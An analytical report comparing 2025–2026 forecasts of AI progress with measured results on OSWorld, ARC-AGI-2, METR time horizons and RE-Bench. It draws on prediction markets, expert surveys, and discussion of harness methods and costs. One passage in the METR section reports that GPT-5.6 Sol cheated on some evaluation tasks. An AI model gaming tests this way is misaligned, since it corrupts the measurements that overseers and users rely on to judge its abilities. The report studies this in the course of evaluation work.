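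This undermines the main reason for low forecasts in the survey. A model that is bad at reading screens but good at programming can avoid reading the screen for nearly half of the benchmark. CoACT-1, which led in August, combined mouse control with running code directly and scored almost 5 points more than the best system that didn't run code directly. Epoch AI thinks the argument about images was overstated, but that few people knew about these shortcuts when the survey was open.

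The shortcuts do not account for all of the progress. By the end of December, the best single-run score, 67.1%, came from a harness built by the automation company UiPath that did not use code directly. The distinction is imperfect, because agents without coding tools sometimes find their own. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing software for editing spreadsheets when its harness had not supplied any.

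### The second AI 2027 target

AI 2027 also forecast an OSWorld score of 80% for Agent-1, a fictional model released to the public in early 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues said this matched a skilled but non-expert human, although their footnote for mid-2025 had given such a person's score as 70%.

If "early 2026" also means the end of the period, the deadline was the end of April. Yutori dates the first score above 80% to 20 April 2026, when Holo3, a model H Company built specifically for computer use, averaged 80.4% over two runs. So AI reached this target on time after missing the summer one. The schedule had become much easier, since it required a gain of only 15 points in the eight months after August 2025.

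The match is weaker than it looks, because Agent-1 is a general-purpose model whose main strength is AI research, while Holo3 is a specialist. On 9 July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became the first general-purpose model to score above 80% on the leaderboard without added tools. Holo3's two runs also differed enough that their average could easily have been a little under 80%.

Scores kept rising through the summer. Intelligence Indeed's harness, which could run code, reached 90.2% on 25 July, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on 1 August using only the screen. The commenter who expected scores to stop near 70% was wrong by at least 20 points, though repairs in July 2025 removed some of the faults that prediction was based on.

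OSWorld is now of little use for comparing the best systems. Epoch AI had judged about 10% of its tasks to be seriously faulty, so a system that scores near 90% has few valid tasks left to solve. Higher scores are possible because some of the faults let wrong answers pass.

### Do errors compound?

Errors compound over a long task, which is one reason to expect less of agents. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and cannot recover from an error, its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete about 36% of 50-step tasks.

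| Steps in the task | Chance of success at 98% per step | Chance of success at 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 97% |
| 30 | 55% | 86% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 318 | 0.2% | 20% |

Task length explains little of the August 2025 shortfall. Only about 5% of OSWorld's tasks need more than 50 steps and 12% need more than 20, so Epoch AI doubts that length accounts for much of the difference between models.

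The formula also assumes that every mistake is final. On a desktop, an agent can often press undo, close a window it opened by mistake or try another menu, if it has enough steps left. On Yutori's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Few tasks on the test need more than 20 steps, so it must have spent many of the extra steps on detours and fixing mistakes.

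Another way to deal with errors is to run the whole task several times and choose the best result. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% on single runs and 69.9% when it picked the run it judged best out of ten. If its failures had been independent, at least one of the ten runs would have succeeded on practically every task, and perfect selection would have brought the score close to 100%. The actual gain was 7.3 points. Either the agent kept failing the same tasks, for example because it misunderstood an instruction the same way each time, or it often failed to recognise its own successful runs.

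High scores, whether achieved or forecast, did not mean that people could rely on these agents. AI 2027 described the agents it expected to score 65% as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and as struggling to find users. The AI Futures Project later judged both descriptions broadly right.

OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab introduced on 26 June 2026, tests reliability over much longer tasks than the original OSWorld. OpenAI and Meta used it to evaluate GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, each with many weighted checkpoints. The full-completion score is the percentage of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that passes nine of ten equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of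 90% and a full-completion score of zero. Only the full-completion score resembles the original OSWorld's pass-or-fail scoring.

Tao Yu, one of OSWorld's creators, wrote on X that tasks went from about 30 steps in the original benchmark to about 318 in the new one, and that high scores fell from 83% to 21% (Yu, 2026). If the 21% is for full completion, compounding errors could account for most of the drop. An agent that gets 99.5% of its steps right would complete 86% of 30-step tasks and 20% of 318-step tasks, close to both of Yu's figures. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the new tasks are also more complicated and the number of steps varies widely around the average. But the same agent could plausibly produce both scores. A forecaster who saw 83% on the original and expected a similar score on tasks ten times as long would have been about 60 points too high.

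## Was progress on ARC-AGI-2 overestimated?

Traders on Manifold expected too much of the 2025 ARC Prize contest, in which teams try to solve the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with about $50 of computing power. Their error is weak evidence of what the best AI systems could do without that limit. When the organisers announced the winning score of 24%, a commercial model running at about 150 times the cost had already scored 54% on a similar set of puzzles. Another reached 84.6% within three months.

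### The puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version of the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task contains two or more solved examples, with a median of three. Each example is a pair of grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

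Suppose the examples show blue outlines on a black background. In the second grid of each pair, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and those with gaps are still empty. Most people would soon see that the rule is to fill closed shapes. Every task has a different rule, so knowing this one isn't enough to solve the next.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 and harder puzzles. According to *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* by Case and Danger, the benchmark's designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, gave the puzzles to people to measure their difficulty, and usually combined two or more rules in each puzzle. In the invented example, the colour of the filling might also depend on how many outlines the grid contains.

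Between two and ten untrained people tried each task, and at least two of them solved it. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, therefore gives humans a score of 100%, but this score is for the group as a whole. The average tester scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Official scores come from two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. ARC Prize sends the semi-private set to commercial models over the internet, so some of those tasks may have leaked to AI companies. ARC Prize keeps the private set offline and uses it only for final contest scores.

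### The contest and the leaderboard

ARC Prize (2025) ran the contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, from 26 March to 3 November. Kaggle's computers ran the entries without internet access, so teams could not use commercial models such as GPT and Claude, which run on their owners' servers. Teams also had to publish their code to win a prize. Those that scored at least 85% on the private set would share a grand prize of $700,000, and the five best teams would win smaller prizes whatever they scored.

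Each entry could use four Nvidia L4 processors for up to 12 hours. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) explains that one run covers both hidden sets, so $50 pays for 240 tasks at about 21 cents each. ARC Prize also mentioned a cost of roughly $2.50 a task as a condition for the grand prize, but the hardware limit was much tighter.

The organisers also keep a leaderboard with no limit on computing power or ban on internet access. It uses the semi-private set, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. ARC-AGI-2 therefore had two top scores at any time in 2025, one for open systems on a small budget and one for any system, whatever it cost to run.

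### What people expected of the contest

In Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025*, 202 traders put the chance at 49%, according to a copy of the page stored in mid-December 2024. The price may be older than the copy, but probably by no more than a few weeks, because the comments cite a paper from November 2024. The price predates OpenAI's announcement of o3.

Traders gave few detailed reasons. One optimist, asked why he expected 85% when the best score was about 30%, said his view was mostly "vibes based", but that the tasks seemed easy and companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. Others pointed to test-time training, in which a model adjusts its own weights on a puzzle's solved examples before answering. The November paper had used it to reach 53% on public puzzles, and 61.9% when combined with a method that writes programs.

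Nobody won the grand prize in 2025, but the traders had made their forecasts for a contest with easier puzzles. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on another way of solving these puzzles, reports that the contest record on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. ARC Prize then replaced ARC-AGI-1 with ARC-AGI-2, a change that a commenter on the market had complained about in advance. The market's rule kept the threshold at 85% regardless of what the organisers did. A later page lists what seems to be the same question, limited to the 2024 puzzles, at 9%.

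The 49% forecast therefore can't be counted as a clear overestimate, though it was probably still too high for the original puzzles. The best-known harness on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, built by the developer Berman, used Grok-4, a commercial model that the contest did not allow. It scored 79.6%, short of the 85% threshold, and cost about $8.42 a task, about 40 times the contest's budget.

Forecasts made after the switch are easier to judge. In Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, traders bet on which ten-point range would contain the winning score. An undated copy with 29 traders shows an expected score of 41.5%. That figure is a mean, raised by small chances of very high scores, and the prices of the ranges imply a median of about 37%.

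Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) asked users of a public forecasting site a similar question from July to early November. Seventeen people answered, compared with an average of 154 on the site's older questions. Their final forecast gave a 54% chance of a score between 20% and 30%, and a 28% chance of a score between 30% and 45%.

ARC Prize (2025) announced on 5 December that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per task. The table compares the two forecasts, with medians and means calculated from the published ranges.

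| Forecast | Forecasters | Below 20% | 20% to 30% | 30% or more | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, undated copy | 29 | 4% | 23% | 73% | 37% | 41.5% |
| Good Judgment Open, final | 17 | 15% | 54% | 32% | 26.5% | 29% |

Manifold's median was 13 points too high. Good Judgment Open's was 2.5 points too high, or about three puzzles out of 120. Nguyen and Trinh later ran several versions of the winning team's model more than once each, and the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two points. Good Judgment Open's error is therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

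The difference between the two crowds may be mostly due to timing. Good Judgment Open's final forecast dates from the end of the contest, when the standings were public. The Manifold copy could date from any time after the contest's announcement in March. Without a date, nobody can calculate its pace ratio or say how much its traders knew.

Prices on Manifold were also inconsistent. The ranges in that copy gave a 26% chance of a score of 50% or more, while a separate market on the same outcome, listed on the same page, gave 16%. A trader could have profited from the gap unless one of the prices was out of date. Other copies of the page list the separate market at 19% and at 6%.

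That market, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025*, had 78 traders and resolved to "no". Several were unsure of its terms. One asked whether a score by any AI lab under any conditions would count, and others had to explain the $50 limit. Another said he had lost money after a linked market rose above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, which could not enter the contest.

A larger group of forecasters did not expect a big jump in scores. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), 124 people forecast the top score on the contest's public leaderboard on 31 August. Their median on 1 August was 23.95%, with half of the probability between 22% and 26.7%. This was close to NVARC's final score of 24.03%, but partly by luck, because the leaderboard used the semi-private set and teams had two more months to improve after 31 August.

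Forecasters who followed the standings also had to allow for scores dropping at the end. NVARC had reported 27.64% on hidden tasks during 2025, and the third-placed team, MindsAI, had reported 15.42% but finished with 12.64%. The higher scores probably came from the semi-private set, in which case both teams lost about three points when ARC Prize tested them on the private set. That drop alone would explain Good Judgment Open's miss. The outcome also depended heavily on one team, since the runner-up scored only 16.53%.

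### Scores without the cost limit

Commercial models at first scored near zero on ARC-AGI-2. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% at its medium setting, and higher settings timed out or gave no answer on most tasks. By early December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54% in a harness built by the AI company Poetiq. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026.

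*Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) gives costs for several systems in mid-2026, including its own harness for Gemini 3.1 Pro and another from the company Imbue. ARC Prize has separate verified and community leaderboards, and scores reported by harness developers are less certain than verified ones.

| Period | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | NVARC (contest, private set) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
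| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | About $30 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Mid-2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with the *Bottleneck* harness | 87.8% | $3.98 |
| Mid-2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Imbue's harness | 95.1% | $8.71 |

The Manifold traders' median forecast of 37% was 13 points above the contest result but 17 points below the best score at any price. A trader who thought commercial models counted could have had a reasonable view of AI progress and still lost the bet, because the resolution rule excluded the systems that were improving fastest.

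Dated forecasts of the commercial scores are rare, and they don't show that progress was overestimated. A footnote to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* said it would not be surprising if the top score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026. The top score on that date was 54%. However, this prediction gave no probability, and a forecaster who expected a top score of 10% could have written the same sentence.

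The Manifold market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* had a deadline of 1 April 2026. About six weeks earlier, with the price at 48%, one trader argued that the chance was below 5%. The trader gave the best score as 54% and wrote that the 36-point rise needed would be the largest in the benchmark's history. Another trader replied that the analysis was outdated. Deep Think had scored 84.6%, covering 31 of those 36 points in a single step, and the market's creator had acknowledged the score by 16 February.

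The price later fell to 32%, and then to 18% in a copy archived on 24 March. The rules excluded harnesses built specifically for ARC-AGI, so Imbue's 95.1% would probably not have qualified even if it had come in time. Traders were therefore probably too optimistic about the last few points when the price was 48%, but the account that bet against them had badly underestimated how quickly the earlier points would be gained.

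### How refinement loops buy points

Much of the difference in scores between cheap and expensive runs comes from what ARC Prize calls refinement loops, which write a candidate solution, test it, and use the errors to write a better one. ARC puzzles suit this method because every task comes with solved examples. The harness can check whether a program turns the first grid of each example into the second, and it doesn't need to use the hidden answer to do so. A program that passes is a plausible statement of the rule.

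In the invented puzzle with the blue outlines, a model might first write a program that fills every outline with yellow. When the harness runs it on the examples, the program fails on the second because it fills an outline that has a gap. The harness reports the wrong cells to the model, which then writes a program that fills only areas with no path to the edge of the grid. If the new program reproduces every example, the harness applies it to the test grid and submits the result.

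The repeated runs used on OSWorld are less reliable, because the agent has to judge its own work without solved examples. But a program can also pass all the examples on ARC-AGI-2 and still fail the test. If every closed outline in the examples were also larger than every open one, a program that filled only large outlines would pass them all and might fail the test grid.

Every round costs money. ARC Prize measured Gemini 3 Pro at 31% and $0.81 a task. Poetiq's harness raised the score to 54% at $31 a task. That is 23 more points for 38 times the cost, or a little over four points per doubling of cost. According to Poetiq, the method worked about as well with Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly $60 a task.

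Commercial models also refine their answers internally by reasoning for longer. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. The extra reasoning was unnecessary there, but on harder puzzles it lets a model notice that an idea fails and try another.

A contest entry can use the same methods but has very little time for them. Nguyen and Trinh used Qwen3.8-27B, a freely available model small enough to run on the contest's hardware. ARC Prize had measured it at 42.4% with no time limit, at a cost of $0.45 a task, and at 22.8% on its lowest reasoning setting. Under the contest's limits, they first scored 26.8%. They calculated that in 12 hours the hardware could produce about 62,000 tokens for each test grid, enough for one long attempt but not two.

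They eventually reached 44.0% with the same model, mostly by using the time better. Their system started a long first attempt at every puzzle before any second attempt. After each answer, it also wrote a short program and checked it against the solved examples.

Because the ARC-AGI-2 contest has a strict cost limit, forecasters have to predict how cheap a given level of ability will become. Scores within the limit can lag well behind the best score, so forecasters who extrapolate from headline results tend to overestimate contest scores. Treating contest scores as a measure of what AI can do leads them to underestimate scores on the leaderboard.

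Costs have also fallen fast. Deep Think scored 31 points more than Poetiq's December system for less than half the price, and by mid-2026 the *Bottleneck* harness had passed 87% at about an eighth of that price. In December 2025, ARC Prize judged that engineering was the main obstacle to 85% accuracy, but that reaching it efficiently still needed new science and ideas. The judgement about accuracy held up. Nguyen and Trinh's results suggest that ordinary engineering could also improve efficiency a good deal.

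### Did the models already know the format?

The commercial scores may exaggerate how well models handle unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize gives models the grids as lists of numbers, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data must have contained a lot of ARC material.

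Knowing the colour code isn't enough to solve a puzzle, and nobody has shown that the model had seen the hidden tasks. ARC Prize suspects a broader effect than memorization. The public puzzles resemble the hidden ones closely enough that a model trained on many of them could become good at this kind of puzzle without becoming equally good at working out new rules elsewhere. ARC Prize could not tell whether companies had trained models this way deliberately, or how many points it added to their scores.

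If training on ARC-style puzzles raised the commercial scores by a lot, people who expected slower progress were less wrong about reasoning in general than about the scores. This doesn't excuse the contest forecasts, because the contest allowed such training and the leading teams relied on it. NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million puzzle samples, including altered copies, and still finished 13 points below Manifold's median forecast.

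Training on more puzzles did not always raise scores. When Nguyen and Trinh trained NVARC's released model further on 1,920 real puzzles, its average score rose from 29.0% to 31.7%. Adding up to 95,993 artificial puzzles did not raise it further. The model had already been trained heavily on puzzles, so this result is weak evidence of how much a general-purpose model gains from its first few thousand.

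### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest has no final result yet. ARC Prize (2026) set 2 November as the deadline for entries and 4 December for the announcement. The hardware limits are the same as in 2025, according to *ARCANA* (2026), which describes a small system designed to run within them.

Scores have since risen well above the 2025 winner's 24%. Case and Danger combined NVARC's model with a program that searches for rules without a neural network, and reached 31.53% on the contest's public standings. Nguyen and Trinh report 56.67% on the semi-private set, using a larger Qwen model cut down to fit the processors' memory. If their entry loses about three points on the private set, as NVARC and MindsAI apparently did, it will still score more than twice as high as the 2025 winner. It would then reach the score that Manifold's traders expected for 2025, about a year late.

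Nguyen and Trinh's best score was still 28 points short of 85%. In a copy of Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027* stored in June 2026, 83 traders put the chance at 45%. One account estimated about 12%, citing the 61-point gap between 24% and 85% with eight months left, but that gap had shrunk by more than half by November.

But the 45% may not be a forecast of an 85% score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) moved the 85% threshold to a separate $150,000 bonus. The grand prize, now $275,000, goes to the team with the best write-up of its solution, judged on six criteria. Under an earlier version of the rules, the top-scoring team would have won it, whatever its score.

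The "primary rule" of Manifold's question requires 85%, but under a further clause, if the organisers change the threshold, any payout of the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize will settle the question. The market could therefore resolve to "yes" in December even if no team comes near 85%, and a trader who knew about the new rules might have bought at 45% expecting that outcome.

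## Were forecasts for long tasks too high?

One well-known forecast for long tasks was clearly too high. A graph that the AI Futures Project published with AI 2027 in April 2025 showed the best AI system completing 80% of software tasks that take a person four hours by the end of that year. The longest tasks on which any system had a measured success rate of 80% took a person about 66 minutes. But the graph contained an error, and progress kept pace with the corrected version. Several forecasts made in 2026 seem too low, although their deadlines have not passed and the newest models are hard to measure.

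### How METR measures a time horizon

All of these forecasts use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually much longer than the AI takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, estimated o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes. It also found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

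METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed, or estimates the time if it has no successful attempt to go on. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in an analysis of its own modelling choices. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance of success on a task is

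p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the figures in METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, one-sixth as long. This corresponds to a β of about 0.77, so each halving of a task's length multiplies the model's odds of success by about 1.7, and going from 50% to 80% success takes about 2.6 halvings.

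Part of this difference comes from the fitting method. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures flatten the whole curve, which pushes the 50% and 80% horizons apart. To test this, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Until 3 March 2026, METR's method also contained a mistake that flattened the curves further. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

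A 50% horizon also describes a model's success across tasks of that length, and its chance of passing any one of them can be much higher or lower than 50%. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which at the time had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

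Different models can hold the record at the 50% and 80% success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 has a much longer 50% horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro (12.0 hours against 6.4) but a shorter 80% horizon (70 minutes against 90). A forecast therefore has to specify the success rate.

### The error in AI 2027's graph

The AI 2027 graph showed 80% horizons growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another user replied that the graph showed four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then.

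No 2025 model reached an 80% horizon of four hours. By METR's current figures, the longest was GPT-5.2's 66 minutes, so the four-hour value on the graph was 3.6 times too long. Even the longest 80% horizon that METR had published by May 2026 was only 3 hours 6 minutes.

AI Futures Project compared the measured 80% horizons with two curves from its April 2025 model. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the original graph, which contained a graphing error. The second curve, without that error, was a central example of the model's runs in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of that curve. The group says the ratio would have fallen between these two if it had used its newer model in April 2025.

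Readers in April 2025 saw only the faster curve, so the published forecast was an overestimate. The corrected ratio is better evidence about the reasoning behind the forecast. However, the model could produce many curves, and the group had to choose one for the comparison.

Horizons kept up with the corrected curve in 2025, but the curve becomes much steeper after that. AI Futures Project wrote that a central trajectory at AI 2027's speed implies an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026. Three 40-hour weeks are 120 hours, about 39 times METR's figure from May, or a little over five doublings. To reach 120 hours by 31 December, the horizon would have to double every 45 days from the date METR published that figure. METR currently estimates that 50% horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach about 11 hours by the end of the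 year.

In the group's newer model, a trajectory that matches AI 2027's speed reaches horizons of about a year by the end of 2026, which is an even harder target. The group published both figures in early 2026, but neither was its own forecast. At the time, it judged that progress on its quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and its members expected the main events to happen years later than in the scenario. If the horizon falls short of three weeks, that will confirm the group's own view that the scenario was too fast.

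*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with such curves. Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

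The best 80% horizon was still about 20 minutes in mid-2025, inside the easy range, so anyone who extended its trend then risked overestimating later progress. But growth has not slowed since. The best 80% horizon nearly tripled in the roughly four months between the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and the release of the model that held the record in May 2026.

### What the May figure leaves out

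An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview holds that record of 3 hours 6 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. The model's 50% horizon was about 17 hours, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. When METR (2026) introduced these tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates.

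In August 2026, METR's results page listed the later models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured. METR did test GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

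On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models' abilities that bear on AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The May figure is therefore out of date as a measure of the best models, and the 39-fold gap probably overstates how far they are from three work weeks.

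Measurement error could account for some of the gap, but not most of it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double recent 80% horizons. Even if both corrections raised the May figure, it would still be about eight times too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

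### Low forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 had mostly been too high. On 14 January 2026, she predicted on Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. At the average pace since 2019, it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she added a few hours in case progress had sped up.

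Five weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of more than 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, didn't take the new figure literally because its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks of at least eight hours at least once. She found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours.

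Cotra also offered a reason why horizons might grow faster and faster. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a month-long software project usually divides into smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a larger project while others worked on the pieces. Cotra doubted this would fully work, because breaking up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But the argument supports the general shape of AI 2027's curve, regardless of its timing.

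Her January forecast was for the longest horizon METR would report, and by that measure it has not yet proved too low. The best figure METR had published by May was about 17 hours, inside her range and below her median of 24 hours. A shortage of long tasks could make that median look too high even if the models had passed it. The 100-hour guess does not have this problem, because it concerns what METR would find if it could measure horizons that long.

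Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast the best 80% horizon at the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR published its figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. That was already above the public's median, and the increase from 1.5 hours was 84% of the gain that the experts expected by December.

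The experts' median implied a doubling time of about seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, also plotted a return to that pace as one possible path, although it estimated that the horizon for recent models was doubling every 3.5 months. LEAP's experts seem to have given the older trend too much weight. They also gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If that horizon doubled every 129 days from May, it would reach eight hours around the beginning of November 2026.

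The table compares these forecasts with METR's figures. Those for the end of 2026 are provisional.

| Forecast | Made | For | Success rate | Forecast horizon | Best figure published by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, original graph | April 2025 | End of 2025 | 80% | About 4 hours | 66 minutes (2025 models) |
| AI 2027's speed, corrected curve | Stated early 2026 | End of 2026 | 80% | About 120 hours | 3.1 hours |
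| Cotra | January 2026 | End of 2026 | 50% | 24 hours | About 17 hours |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | End of 2026 | 80% | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | End of 2026 | 80% | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours |
| LEAP public | April to May 2026 | End of 2026 | 80% | 3 hours | 3.1 hours |

A forecast for a different kind of horizon, the length of task a model can do without first writing out any reasoning, was too low by years. Using test data up to April 2026, researchers gave a median prediction that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts that model, released in September 2026, at 15 to 40 minutes, with 8 minutes as the low end of the possible range.

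### Betting on the doubling time

AI Digest's survey for 2026 asked for the doubling time of METR's horizons instead of a single year-end value. A shorter doubling time means faster growth, so a forecast that is too low overestimates progress. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses the same rule. The resolver takes every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record and fits a line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates. An unusually high final measurement therefore matters less than it would if only the first and last records counted.

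In a copy of the market from about March 2026, traders gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under three months, 35% to three to four months, 25% to four to five months, and 21% to anything longer. The median was about 3.9 months. One trader calculated that the answer would have been 3.7 months if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6.

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the horizon after a year. Starting from just under five hours, a horizon that doubles every six months reaches about 19 hours after a year. It reaches about 39 hours if it doubles every four months, and about 77 if it doubles every three. One trader bet 12,000 mana against a doubling time of under three months when that outcome was trading at 7%. It later traded at 18%.

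METR's November update complicates the question. The market will use a new set of tasks only if it is a clear successor, meaning that its tasks are about as difficult as older tasks of the same length. Open-ended tasks that require judgement may be harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, so Lifland, who makes the final decision, may have to rule on whether a set containing them qualifies. Replacing tasks can change the answer considerably. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

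### RE-Bench

The AI Digest survey for 2025 covered RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning problems, but not time horizons. Five of the problems also belong to METR's time-horizon suite. Each problem starts with working code that the system must improve, for example by making it run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means matching a strong human solution, so a system that beats that solution scores above 1.

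Respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1, up from about 0.6. According to Epoch AI, the result was 1.13, so the forecast was very slightly too low, but the direction of the error is uncertain. The result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. If it had averaged less than about 1.03 on the other two, its overall score would have fallen below the median forecast. However, nobody had evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI thinks either might have done better.

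The survey's background information gave a maximum for each problem, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53 and averaging 1.82. Several respondents gave impossible forecasts above 1.82, probably because they had not considered the limit. Respondents who forecast 1.2 or higher tended to argue that companies would train for such problems and that AI systems get fast feedback on them.

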